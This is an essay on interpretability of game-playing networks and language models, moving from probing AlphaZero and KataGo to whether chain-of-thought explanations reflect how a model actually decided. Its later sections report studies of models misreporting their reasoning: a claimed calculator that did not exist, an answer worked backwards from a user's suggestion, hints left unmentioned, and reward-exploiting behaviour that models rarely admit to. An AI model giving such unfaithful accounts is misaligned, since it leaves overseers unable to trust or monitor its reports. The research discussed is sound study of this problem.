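Tom McGrath and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, searched AlphaZero's network for concepts that human players use. They labelled a large set of chess positions with facts such as whether a king was in check, or how an ordinary chess program scored king safety. Then they tested whether a simple weighted formula could recover these labels from the numbers in each layer of the network, and for many concepts it could. They also used human concepts to predict the network's estimate of who was winning. Early in training, the main predictor was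 the pieces each side had left. King safety and the mobility of the pieces became important later. In Go, Nicholas Tomlin, Andre He and Dan Klein (2022) found they could partly predict from a network's internal numbers which technical terms human commentators had used about a position.

These results are evidence that the networks' knowledge has something in common with ours. But a network can contain information that doesn't affect its output. Even if a formula can recover from the network whether a king is in check, the network may not have chosen its move because of the check.

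To show that something inside a network influences its move, researchers have to change it and see whether the move changes. Erik Jenner and colleagues did this with Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). They switched off the program's search, so that the network had to pick a move in a single pass. They took chess puzzles and altered each position slightly so that the solution no longer worked. Then they copied the network's internal numbers for one square from the altered position into the original. This often had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of move if the square was the one the player would move to on her second move, after the opponent's reply. They could also predict that second move from the network's internal numbers 92% of the time in these puzzles.

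So this network's choice sometimes depends on future moves, even without a search. Part of what looks like a mere feeling may be closer to working through a line of play. However, Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not, so their results don't show how common this is in ordinary positions.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports signs that Leela's network can use information about positions up to seven moves ahead and consider more than one line, though how far it looked ahead varied a great deal between positions. *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) reports which move the network would have chosen if it had stopped after each layer. Sometimes the middle layers had the correct solution to a puzzle and the later layers replaced it, often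 with a safer move. In those cases, an account of only the look-ahead would omit what decided the move.

### Patterns among ten stones

In *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023) tried to express KataGo's evaluations in terms close to logic. They chose ten stones in a position, removed them in every possible combination, and recorded how the value network's score for White changed.

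In an invented example, White's score is 0 without stones A and B, 0.2 with only A, 0.3 with only B, and 1.1 with both. Separately the stones add 0.5, so the remaining 0.6 is due to having both. Zhou and colleagues call this an AND pattern, because its effect disappears if either stone is missing. An OR pattern has an effect if at least one of its stones is present. They calculate a larger group's effect in the same way, by subtracting the effects of all the smaller groups inside it.

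Ten stones form 1,024 possible groups, counting the empty one. Zhou and colleagues found that between 80% and 85% of the patterns had a negligible effect, so a minority of them could approximately reproduce the network's scores for all combinations of the ten stones. The subtraction guarantees that the full set of AND patterns would reproduce any program's scores, but it doesn't guarantee that a minority would come close, so this finding reveals something specific to KataGo.

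But most of the remaining patterns involved many stones, and such patterns tend to apply to only one position, so they did not form a short list of principles. In one example, patterns of three stones also appeared in a second position, but a pattern of eight stones did not. Like the list of 352,716 entries for the dog-show judge, a list of large patterns may describe the answers without showing what they have in common.

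The network's scores also don't determine how much of an effect belongs to AND patterns and how much to OR patterns, so Zhou and colleagues chose the division that kept the total strength of the patterns small. In real games both sides have about the same number of stones, but removing stones can leave one colour with far more. This distorts the network's scores, so they developed a correction. Even with this correction, the patterns cover only ten stones and one network, and they leave out the search that uses the network.

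Professional players found that many of the results fitted their understanding of Go, but a few conflicted with it. The conflicting results could be new knowledge about the game or mistakes by KataGo, which people have beaten with unusual moves.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero does

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked in AlphaZero for chess ideas that human players didn't already have, and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

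The researchers compared the line AlphaZero preferred in its search with lines it had rejected. For each comparison, they looked for a *concept vector*, a set of weights on the network's internal numbers that gave a consistently higher weighted sum along the preferred line (or a lower one, if the plan was to avoid something). They set as many weights as possible to zero to keep the concept simple. Then they tested whether an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn each concept from example positions, and discarded the 97.6% that failed. They also removed concepts that the network's internal numbers for human games could represent as well as its numbers for AlphaZero's own games could.

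Four grandmasters each tried to solve a set of puzzles, positions that strongly exemplified three or four of the concepts. Then they studied AlphaZero's answers to the same puzzles, along with lines from its search. Finally, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Score before | Score after | Probable number correct |
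|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 0, then 5, out of 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 4, then 7, out of 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 3, then 5, out of 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 6, then 7, out of 16 |

The last column is inferred from the percentages and the four puzzles per concept in each stage. All the grandmasters improved, but the fourth solved only one more puzzle. The published version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomasev and colleagues, 2025), describes the human study as preliminary and small in scale.

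The second set of puzzles may also have been easier, since Schut and colleagues say that difficulty could vary. All four grandmasters received the teaching, so there was no comparison group that tried both sets without seeing AlphaZero's answers, which would have shown how much people improve by doing more puzzles. It would also help to show some players AlphaZero's answers to unrelated positions, because a dozen surprising answers might teach a grandmaster to distrust the first natural move, and that would raise her score without teaching her any particular concept. Schut and colleagues did make this comparison for the computer student, which improved much less when trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games than on examples of the concept.

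The players' comments show more about what they learned than their scores do. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, provoking a pawn into attacking it, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the area around Black's king, which in one line let White give up the queen for two lesser pieces and still come out ahead. After seeing the lines, the grandmaster called the move clever and correctly explained that it provoked the pawn. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on that concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

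In another puzzle, a grandmaster chose the same pawn move as AlphaZero but missed a later queen move that was part of AlphaZero's plan. The answer counted as correct, although the reasoning was partly different. Some players mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose another, which counted as wrong. So the scores measure how often players chose AlphaZero's move, and only indirectly whether they had grasped its concepts.

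The grandmasters also never received a rule. Schut and colleagues write that communicating such concepts might require new language, and that they avoided the problem by relying on strong players to generalise from examples. Fan Hui seems to have learned from AlphaGo similarly. Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* records him as saying that his match had made him a better player and shown him things he had not seen before, and his world ranking reportedly rose from 633 to around 300 within months. This matters for the portability claim because people may be able to learn some of what a program uses even if nobody can yet write it down.

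## Must an explanation understood apart from the machine differ from the real one?

The four grandmasters learned something from AlphaZero without anyone stating it as a rule. One of them also put an idea into words, explaining that AlphaZero's bishop move provoked a pawn. According to the portability claim, an explanation that people can understand in this way cannot be the one the program used. In the thread that dhruva opened, Joe in Australia makes the claim in a single sentence, but the reasoning behind it seems to be this:

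1. A state of AlphaGo produced its move.
2. That state makes sense only on the hardware.
3. The explanation actually used is whatever produced the move.
4. An explanation that a person can comprehend off the hardware makes sense without the hardware.
5. Therefore, no explanation that a person can comprehend off the hardware is the one actually used.

The conclusion follows, and premises 1 and 4 are hard to deny. The trouble lies in the other two.

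Premise 3 treats an explanation as the same thing as the process it explains. On that reading the claim is trivially true, because a description of a process is never the process itself. But this applies to every explanation. It is equally true when a plumber explains that a pipe burst because the water in it froze. If that is all the claim means, it gives us no reason to be less satisfied with explanations of AlphaGo than with the plumber's.

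Joe in Australia probably meant more than this, since he says that AlphaGo could offer only a map of how someone could reach its conclusion. The substantive claim is that no account a person can follow identifies what actually made the difference to the move. This is not true by definition, and it could hold for one move and fail for another. It fails for simple accounts such as "the value network made the difference", which an engineer can test and a person can understand without a computer. That account explains very little, though, and it is harder to determine how much more anyone could explain.

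### Can the process leave its hardware?

Taken literally, premise 2 is false of AlphaGo. A trained network is a list of numbers with instructions for multiplying and adding them, and engineers can copy both to another machine. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (Kleiner, 2024) explains why this is possible. Each type of processor has a fixed set of basic operations, and programmers write software in terms of those operations. Two processors that differ in size, speed and internal design can run the same program if both can carry out those operations. A faster machine might run more simulations in AlphaGo's thinking time and choose a different move, but an engineer could record the number of simulations and copy that too.

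Some devices do depend on their hardware, such as the circuit Thompson (1996) describes in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*. Thompson used a chip made of small cells whose functions and connections a computer can reset. He wanted 100 of these cells to distinguish a 1 kilohertz tone from a 10 kilohertz tone. A clock would have made this easy, but he did not provide one, and the cells react tens of thousands of times faster than the tones repeat.

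Thompson started with 50 random settings of the cells, each a string of 1,800 bits, instead of designing the circuit himself. A computer loaded each setting onto the chip and measured how differently the chip responded to the two tones. It then copied the best setting unchanged and made 49 new ones by combining and randomly altering settings from all 50, favouring those with high scores. After 5,000 rounds, which took two to three weeks, the chip gave a steady 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other.

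Thompson found that only 32 of the cells mattered, since holding the other cells' outputs constant made no difference. But some of the 32 had no connection through which they could affect the circuit's output. Holding the output of one of these cells constant badly disrupted the circuit, even though that output was not connected to anything. Thompson suspected that such cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic effects.

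The circuit worked perfectly over the range of about 10°C it had experienced during the experiment. It began to make errors when he warmed the chip with a light bulb or opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening. When he loaded the best setting onto a different part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another 100 rounds of selection restored perfect performance there.

So the 1,800 bits don't fully explain what the circuit did, because the same bits do something slightly different elsewhere. Thompson and a colleague later worked out how two of the circuit's three parts turned brief oscillations in the third into a steady output. They never found out how the circuit registered the length of each pulse, since it appeared inactive until the pulse ended. They guessed that electric charge was slowly building up or draining away somewhere on the chip. Neither their simulation nor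 a version built from separate components could tell the tones apart.

This is the best example of a process that works only on its own hardware, but it doesn't establish the portability claim. If someone located and measured the charge, they could explain the circuit to a person who had never seen the chip. The explanation would have to mention the chip's physical properties, but understanding it would not require having the chip. A geologist can likewise understand why a volcano erupted without being able to build another one.

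### Is a brain more like a program or like Thompson's circuit?

In 2022 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton proposed that future machines might learn to use the quirks of their own hardware. The values such a machine learned would be useless to any other machine, so he called this *mortal computation*, because "it dies with the hardware". Ordinary programs are immortal in this sense. *The Predictive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2023) describes mortal computation similarly, as a system whose hardware and software are no longer clearly separate.

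Kleiner points out that Hinton's idea of mortal computation can be read in two ways. It could mean an ordinary computation that an outside programmer doesn't fully know, for example because the wiring varies from device to device. In that case, better measurements could supply the missing information. Or it could mean that the device uses physical properties that the standard theory of computation leaves out. Then no program could fully describe the device, though a physicist might still be able to describe it.

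A brain seems closer to Thompson's circuit than to AlphaGo. No two people have the same connections between brain cells, so a list of the chess player's connection strengths would be useless in someone else's head. A few degrees of fever can also disturb her thinking.

But some of what she relies on may not be peculiar to her brain. If she said "impossible" because the missing corners have the same colour, another player with a differently wired brain could say it for the same reason. She could also teach him to notice the corners, though his brain would have to develop its own way of doing so, much as the new region of Thompson's chip needed further rounds of selection. The consideration she passes on can be the basis of both their judgements.

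### How a description can leave most things out and still be true

Premise 2 may instead mean that AlphaGo's state makes sense only while the program runs, because nobody can follow millions of numbers on paper. This is true of the full record of those numbers, but a process can have other accurate descriptions.

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which someone can describe a device that processes information. For a pocket calculator, the levels would be as follows.

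| Level | Question | Answer for a calculator working out 47 × 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | What does it work out, and why? | The product of two numbers |
| Algorithmic | By what steps, and on what representations? | 47 × 6 = 282 and 47 × 30 = 1,410, which add up to 1,692 |
| Implementational | What physically carries out the steps? | Voltages in particular transistors |

The second row doesn't mention transistors, but it can still be wrong about how the calculator reached its answer. A calculator that added up 36 copies of 47 would also display 1,692, and the row would be false of that calculator. If the row is true, it describes what happened inside the machine in terms a child can follow.

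More detail can even make an explanation worse. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) uses the philosopher Stephen Yablo's example of a bird that has learned to peck at anything red and pecks at a crimson target. Saying the bird pecked because the target was crimson is more specific than saying it pecked because the target was red, but it wrongly suggests that the bird would have ignored a scarlet one. A record of every number in AlphaGo has the same fault, since most of those numbers could have been slightly different without changing the move.

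However, an incomplete explanation may be a plausible story with no connection to what happened inside the machine. We need a way to tell such a story from an explanation that is incomplete but accurate.

### One cause behind many answers

In 1990, the philosopher Martin Davies proposed a test for tacit knowledge, which *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) applies to language models. For Davies, a system that behaves as if it follows a rule, but doesn't store the rule as a statement, has tacit knowledge of it if the rule corresponds to something inside the system that guides its behaviour. This is narrower than Polanyi's or Collins's use of the term, because it doesn't cover whether anyone can put the rule into words.

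Budding imagines a small network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin". It gets every sentence about the Eiffel Tower right. It might have memorised each sentence separately, or one internal mechanism, which Davies calls a *causal common factor*, might produce all the correct answers. The network tacitly knows that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris only in the second case.

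Both cases would produce the same answers to those sentences, but interfering with the network would distinguish them. If one mechanism is responsible, altering it should change the answer to every sentence about the Eiffel Tower, while the network should still place the Brandenburg Gate in Berlin. If the network memorised the sentences, altering its memory of one should change only the answer to that sentence.

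Davies set two further conditions. First, the inputs and outputs must mean something, which is easy to grant for sentences. Second, inputs with the same meaning must share a feature that sends them to the same mechanism. He thought neural networks fail the second condition, because the word "coffee" produces a somewhat different pattern of activity in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding replies that the patterns need only be similar, as they are in language models.

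As evidence, Budding cites a 2022 experiment in which Kevin Meng and colleagues altered a language model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in another city, such as Rome. They made each change using one sentence, but the model usually gave the new location even when they rephrased the question, and its answers about unrelated facts mostly stayed the same. This suggests that "the model has stored that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris" was a faithful, if brief, explanation of why it used to answer "Paris".

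Budding calls this evidence preliminary. Some edits did not carry over to rephrased questions, and others affected unrelated facts. In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues found that edits to other parts of the model worked about as well as edits to the part where Meng's method had located the fact. So a successful edit shows that the answers have something in common, but it may not show where in the model that common element is stored.

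### Swapping parts between two runs

Davies's test can show that a single rule corresponds to something real. With *causal abstraction*, the theory that Geiger and colleagues develop, a researcher can test a whole sequence of steps. She first says which part of the machine corresponds to each step in her description. Then, in an *interchange intervention*, she runs the machine on one input, replaces the contents of one part with what it contained during a run on another input, and checks whether the output is what her description predicts.

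One of their examples is a task with four shapes, each a triangle, a square or a pentagon. The answer is yes if the first two match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. Otherwise it is no. An obvious method is to check each pair and then compare the results.

Here is a simplified machine for this task. It represents a triangle as 1, a square as 2 and a pentagon as 3. It calculates p, the difference between the first two numbers (ignoring any minus sign), and q, the difference between the last two. Then it calculates

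score = |p − q| − 0.9 × (p + q)

and answers no if the score is above zero. This looks nothing like the obvious method, but it gives the right answer for all 81 inputs.

| Run | p | q | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle, triangle, triangle, square | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | No |
| Square, triangle, triangle, triangle | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | No |
| First run, with p taken from the second | 1 | 1 | −1.8 | Yes |

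Suppose we describe the machine as comparing p, which records whether the first pair matches, with q, which records whether the second pair matches. In the third run, p and q both come from pairs that don't match, so the description predicts a yes. This is a demanding test because the machine answered no in both original runs.

A rival description could come with the same correct list of 81 answers and still be false. It might say that the machine has already determined its answer by the time it calculates p, and that p simply stores that answer. If p stored the answer, moving it from the second run would make the machine answer no. The machine answers yes, so this description is false.

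Our description also leaves out the difference between a p of 1 and a p of 2. A triangle and a square give 1, and a triangle and a pentagon give 2, but we call both pairs "not matching". Swapping a 2 for a 1 never changes the answer, so this omission leaves no gap in the explanation.

There are 6,561 ways to choose the two runs for a swap of p. Geiger and colleagues designed a network for this task by hand and checked by computer that it agreed with the description under all these swaps. In a trained network, the relevant quantities are rarely stored in separate places, so researchers also have to find the combinations of numbers that represent them. They then report the proportion of swaps that the description predicts correctly. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), researchers studying large networks aim only for approximate agreement.

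Simpler tests examine one part at a time. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls a part necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour disappears without it, and sufficient if the part produces the behaviour when it alone is active. Either test can mislead on its own. For example, if two parts can do the same job, removing the one that was doing it may change nothing.

In causal abstraction, the researcher chooses how to translate the machine's numbers into the terms of her description. A false description may pass if the translation is complicated enough to perform the computation she attributes to the machine. Agreement between the description and the machine is stronger evidence when the translation is simple and also works on inputs she did not use to find it.

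Nobody can yet run such swaps on a person. An experimenter can change the chessboard, but can't take the chess player's impression of one board and insert it while she looks at another. So a brain may be no harder to describe than a network, but checking whether the description is true is much harder.

### Processes with no short description

The best remaining argument for the portability claim is that some processes may have no accurate description much shorter than themselves. Most long sequences of bits are like this. Of all the sequences a million bits long, fewer than one in 500 has a description at least ten bits shorter, because there are far fewer descriptions that short than there are sequences.

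Training adjusts the numbers in a Go network to fit regularities in the game, but those regularities need not be few or simple. Suppose a network rates a position at 0.40 by adding up the contributions of 20,000 small features of the board, none of which contributes more than 0.00003. An explanation that cited the ten largest would account for at most 0.0003 of the 0.40. An explanation that said many small features added up would be faithful, but it wouldn't tell a player what to look for.

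A long list may still have a short description. The dog-show judge's 352,716 entries turned out to fit into one sentence, and the 20,000 features might also reflect a few ideas that nobody has named yet. No general method can find the shortest description of an arbitrary sequence, so failing to find a shorter one is only weak evidence that none exists.

Chess endgame tables show that a brief explanation can also fail to give understanding. These tables list the result of every position with only a few pieces left, and a program can build them by working backwards from checkmate. A few sentences can describe this procedure completely. But some of the wins take more than 500 moves, and even grandmasters can't see the purpose of many of them. When a program classifies a position as a win, "it looked the position up in the table" is a faithful account of its process, but doesn't help anyone understand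 the grounds for the classification, which are whatever makes the position winning.

### Knowing everything a Go program knows

The AI safety researcher Daniel Filan has proposed a challenge that would test the limits of understanding. The aim is to know everything about Go that the best available Go program has learned. When he proposed it, the best public program was KataGo.

Filan gives two examples of what someone who understood the program could do. She could say how it would respond to an unfamiliar strategy, such as an opponent who copies its moves on the opposite side of the board, without trying the strategy out. She could also write a new program that plays just like the original, without copying over all its numbers.

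To meet the second requirement, a programmer would have to write a new program from ideas she could state. Training a network to imitate KataGo's moves would only give her a second program she didn't understand. Even the program she wrote herself might match KataGo's moves without reaching them in the same way, as a fitted formula can match a judge's ratings. She would need tests like the swaps above to rule that out.

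Several people who responded to Filan doubted that anyone could hold so much in their head. Some suggested an easier version, in which a system explains any move or position on request, so nobody has to know everything at once. Another suggestion was to test whether a year's course could teach professionals the program's principles. Others objected that "know" means different things for people and programs. A game that KataGo lost in training may remain only as a slight change in some of its weights, and a person can't know that game in the same way without reproducing the network.

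Filan himself listed, as one possible reason for doubt, that nobody could know everything a Go program knows "without essentially being that go bot". This is close to the portability claim and may well be true, but it concerns everything the program knows, whereas Joe in Australia's claim covers any comprehensible explanation of any move. Someone who could never rewrite KataGo might still show that it played a particular move because it would otherwise have lost three stones. She could test this by altering whatever in the network represents the threat to those stones and checking whether KataGo still plays the move.

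## Do machines that can explain themselves say how they decided?

KataGo can't explain its moves, so researchers have to work out the reasons from its calculations. Joe in Australia predicted in 2017 that a program able to talk would do no better, because it could only describe how someone might reach its conclusion. Language models, programs that learn to continue text, can now answer questions and explain their answers on request. Engineers can record a language model's calculations as fully as AlphaGo's, so researchers can compare its explanation with the calculations that produced the answer.

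### Before the answer or after it

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it passes numbers representing the text so far through a fixed series of layers. It then adds the token to the text and starts again, so everything it has already written can influence what it writes next.

If a user asks a model how it got an answer it has already given, the explanation cannot have influenced that answer. It may still be accurate, just as people who had already chosen a home could often say which features had mattered to them.

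A model can write out its reasoning before it answers. Researchers call this text a *chain of thought*, and developers now train *reasoning models* to write long ones. The answer can depend on the chain of thought, but it doesn't have to. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raises the possibility that a model sometimes constructs "a plausible argument for a foregone conclusion".

### How Claude added 36 and 59

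*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, adds 36 and 59 to get 95. The researchers trained a second network to imitate the model's calculations using *features*, parts that tend to respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 9. They then traced which features influenced which others.

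They found two paths running in parallel. One estimated the size of the answer. In this path, features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 led to a feature for a sum near 92. The other path worked out only the last digit, using a memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

When a user asked how it had got the answer, the model replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. This method, which children learn at school, justifies the answer. Its first step resembles what the model did, since the 6 and the 9 did determine the last digit, but the model used a rough estimate instead of carrying the 1. Lindsey and colleagues also traced the answer within this conversation and found the same features, so the model had not switched to the schoolbook method there.

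They suggest that the model learned to add and learned to explain addition in different ways. Training adjusted its weights until it produced correct sums, but it learned to explain addition by imitating text written by people who carried the 1.

The last-digit feature was also active in text that isn't about arithmetic. Volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995, and the model can predict this year by adding 36 to 1959. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 with the one for numbers ending in 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. This is some evidence that the model has tacit knowledge, in Davies's sense, of the addition table, because the same mechanism contributes to different answers.

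The example shows that a model can give a false account of a simple process, but not how often this happens. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and even then captures a small fraction of what happens inside the model.

### A cosine worked out backwards

They also traced three chains of thought. In one, the model had to find the square root of 0.64, and the tracing shows that it really did get its answer from the square root of 64. In another, it had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, but it had none and seems to have guessed.

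In the third case, the model had to find the same cosine and multiply it by 5. The user said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model internally divided 4 by 5, then wrote that the cosine was 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's answer, the model's reasoning consistently ended at the new one. When given a wrong suggestion for the square root, the model did some second-guessing but never changed its answer.

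The third chain of thought shows a cosine followed by a multiplication, in the right order. The cosine came from the conclusion, so it doesn't support the conclusion, but a reader can't tell this from the text.

### Planting a hint

Most studies use a test that doesn't require looking inside the model. The experimenter asks the model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably made the difference, and a faithful explanation should mention it.

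In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues found that suggestions of this kind changed models' answers without appearing in their written reasoning. Those models came before today's reasoning models. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 mentioned it 39% of the time.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 reasoning models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six kinds of hint. One kind only reordered the options and rarely changed an answer. The other five changed 10,276 answers. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the written reasoning had relied on the hint. By its judgement, 69.7% of the written reasoning acknowledged the hint. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's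 Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

| What the hint says | Answers it changed | Share in which the reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|
| You chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's data give this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this letter | 2,829 | 77.7% |
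| This answer comes from unauthorised access to the key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

Young concludes that models are less open about social pressure than about breaking rules. But the low figure in the first row may instead reflect answers that switched by chance, since small changes in wording can sometimes alter a model's answer. Each kind of hint appeared 5,976 times, and the first kind changed only 11% of answers, so any chance switches would make up a larger share of this small group.

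The percentages also depend on the judging method. A procedure that searched for key phrases and sent unclear cases to three other language models gave an overall rate of 82.6%. For one model, Qwen3.5-27B, it gave 98.9% instead of 68.3%. Young's main rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost twice what Chen and colleagues had found, perhaps partly because Young's hints were more explicit. So there is no single reliable figure for how often models mention a hint, although none of the 12 always did.

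In a rougher count based on keywords, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers shown to users did. For GPT-OSS-120B, a model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young describes this as suppression, though a final answer might omit the hint simply because it omits most of the reasoning. Either way, someone who reads only the final answer won't learn what changed it.

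### Is an omission a false account?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that hint experiments confuse an unfaithful account with an incomplete one. A model's calculation involves a huge number of quantities at once, so any description in ordinary sentences must leave most of them out.

When run on three small models, the usual test classified at least 80% of the chains of thought as unfaithful. Replacing each of these chains with three dots changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one. Some of the text had therefore contributed to the answer even though it didn't mention the hint.

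They also had the models write 128 chains of thought for each question. When the hint was about a professor, the chance that at least one of 16 chains would mention it was close to 90% for one model but below 50% for the other two. When the hint was in the formatting of the question, writing more chains made little difference. Zaman and Srivastava take the improvement with the professor hint as a sign that the models' accounts were incomplete rather than false.

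They are right that leaving out a hint doesn't make the rest of the text irrelevant. But a step can influence an answer and still mislead the reader. If Claude used the 0.8 it had written to reach 4, deleting the 0.8 might well have changed the answer, but the reader would still be misled about where the 0.8 came from. A model that mentions the hint in only one of 16 attempts also can't be relied on to mention it in any single attempt.

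Whether the omission matters depends on what the reader wants to know. An explanation that omits the hint does not identify why the model's answer changed when the hint was added, but it may still accurately describe how the argument leads from the question to the answer.

### Planting a thought

A model can learn about a hint by reading it. To test whether a model can report on its own internal state, researchers can change that state directly, without putting any clue in the text.

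In an experiment reported in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers told a model that they might inject a "thought" into its internal numbers, and asked whether it detected one. On some trials they added a pattern associated with a concept, and on others they added nothing. Models sometimes identified the trials with an injection and correctly named the concept. In one example, Claude Opus 4.1 detected a pattern for text in capital letters. It reported an injected thought before it had written anything from which it could have worked this out.

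Claude also described the thought as "overly intense". The researchers warn that this detail may be an embellishment encouraged by the question's wording. Claude's report could therefore be right about the concept but wrong about what the thought was like.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses a similar test in which half of the trials are controls, so a model that always claimed to detect a thought would be wrong half the time.

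These results are evidence that a machine can sometimes report its own internal states. But the model already had information about what to look for, and naming a planted concept is easier than explaining a decision that depends on many.

### What a model can put into words

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) studied why models can report some of their internal states but not others. For each token in a model's vocabulary, they averaged over a thousand texts to find the pattern of internal numbers that makes the model more likely to produce that token, either immediately or later in the text. They call the combinations of a few such patterns the *J-space*.

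When researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, the pattern for "soccer" was active just before it answered "Soccer". When they replaced this pattern with the one for "rugby", it answered "Rugby". They also divided the model's representations of various concepts into the part inside the J-space and the rest. The J-space part typically made up only 6–7% of the variation, but swapping it put the new word among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with only 5% when they swapped the rest.

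The model also uses the same patterns in reasoning that it doesn't write down. Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The pattern for "spider" is active before it answers, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", the model answered "6". Swaps like this produced the expected new answer on 70% of 50 questions. If the model had said it got 8 by identifying the animal as a spider, its explanation would have been faithful.

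Other abilities don't depend on the J-space. If a passage has lines of similar length, the model can continue it and break the lines in about the right place. No patterns for numbers are active in the J-space while it does this, and swapping any number in the forties for one in the sixties doesn't move the line break. But when the researchers asked how long a line was, patterns for numbers appeared and the model answered "46", which the same swap changed to "65".

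Both tasks use information about line length, but the number the model reports isn't what guides its line breaks. Asking the question brings the number into a form that the model can put into words. Similarly, an expert might make a judgement without using any description of what she responds to, and work out a correct one only when someone asks.

The method can directly identify only concepts that have a single-token name, it doesn't show how the concepts fit together, and the researchers can't make sense of some of the results. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) is a commentary on the study by two neuroscientists who work on the theory that inspired it. They wrote the commentary after several exchanges with one of the researchers, while the team was still revising the study, partly in response to their questions. Their scrutiny is useful, but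 it doesn't replace having another group repeat the experiments.

### When the steps have to be on the page

A model has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only so many calculations in a row before it has to choose a token. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 and saw 21, 42 and 49 become prominent in successive layers, so the model didn't need to write anything down. If a problem took hundreds of operations, each depending on the last, the model would probably run out of layers. It would then need to write down intermediate results and read them back, which would make the written steps a necessary part of the calculation.

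There is some evidence that writing has this effect even on school maths problems. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the J-space in Sonnet 4.5, the model's performance fell much less if it could write out its steps than if it had to answer directly. They think the written text partly substituted for the J-space.

A model's written reasoning can be incomplete even when the steps it includes were necessary. A long calculation may contain every number the model needed but omit the hint that led the model to choose that method.

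Qing Lyu and colleagues developed a method called Faithful CoT, which guarantees that the stated steps are the ones used to get the answer. A language model translates a question into a symbolic form, such as a program in Python or in the logic-based language Datalog, and ordinary software then runs it. The software uses only these steps to get the answer, but they don't explain why the model translated the question as it did. Young also points out that many open-ended questions can't be translated in this way.

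### What training does to explanations

Developers often train reasoning models by rewarding correct final answers. This encourages written steps that help the model reach the answer, even if those steps omit some of what influenced the answer. Young reports that Chen and colleagues found such training made models mention hints somewhat more often, but the improvement soon levelled off. When training taught models to exploit hints to earn rewards, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

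Young's comparison also suggests that training matters more than size. Two models, each with 32 billion weights, acknowledged hints 56.3% and 81.0% of the time, and across all 12 models the number of weights in use explained only about 7% of the variation in this rate. However, the models differed in many ways, so the comparison can't show which part of their training was responsible.

Training a model's explanations can also change how it behaves. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles when someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even in conversations without interruptions, and suppressing the related patterns in the J-space undid part of the improvement. So an explanation could become more accurate because the process has changed to match it, much as a proof can become the basis of a belief someone already held.

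Newer models may need to write down less. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that people monitoring GPT-6 Astra, released in September, learn less from its written reasoning than from that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The evidence comes largely from tests that put the model under pressure. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions.

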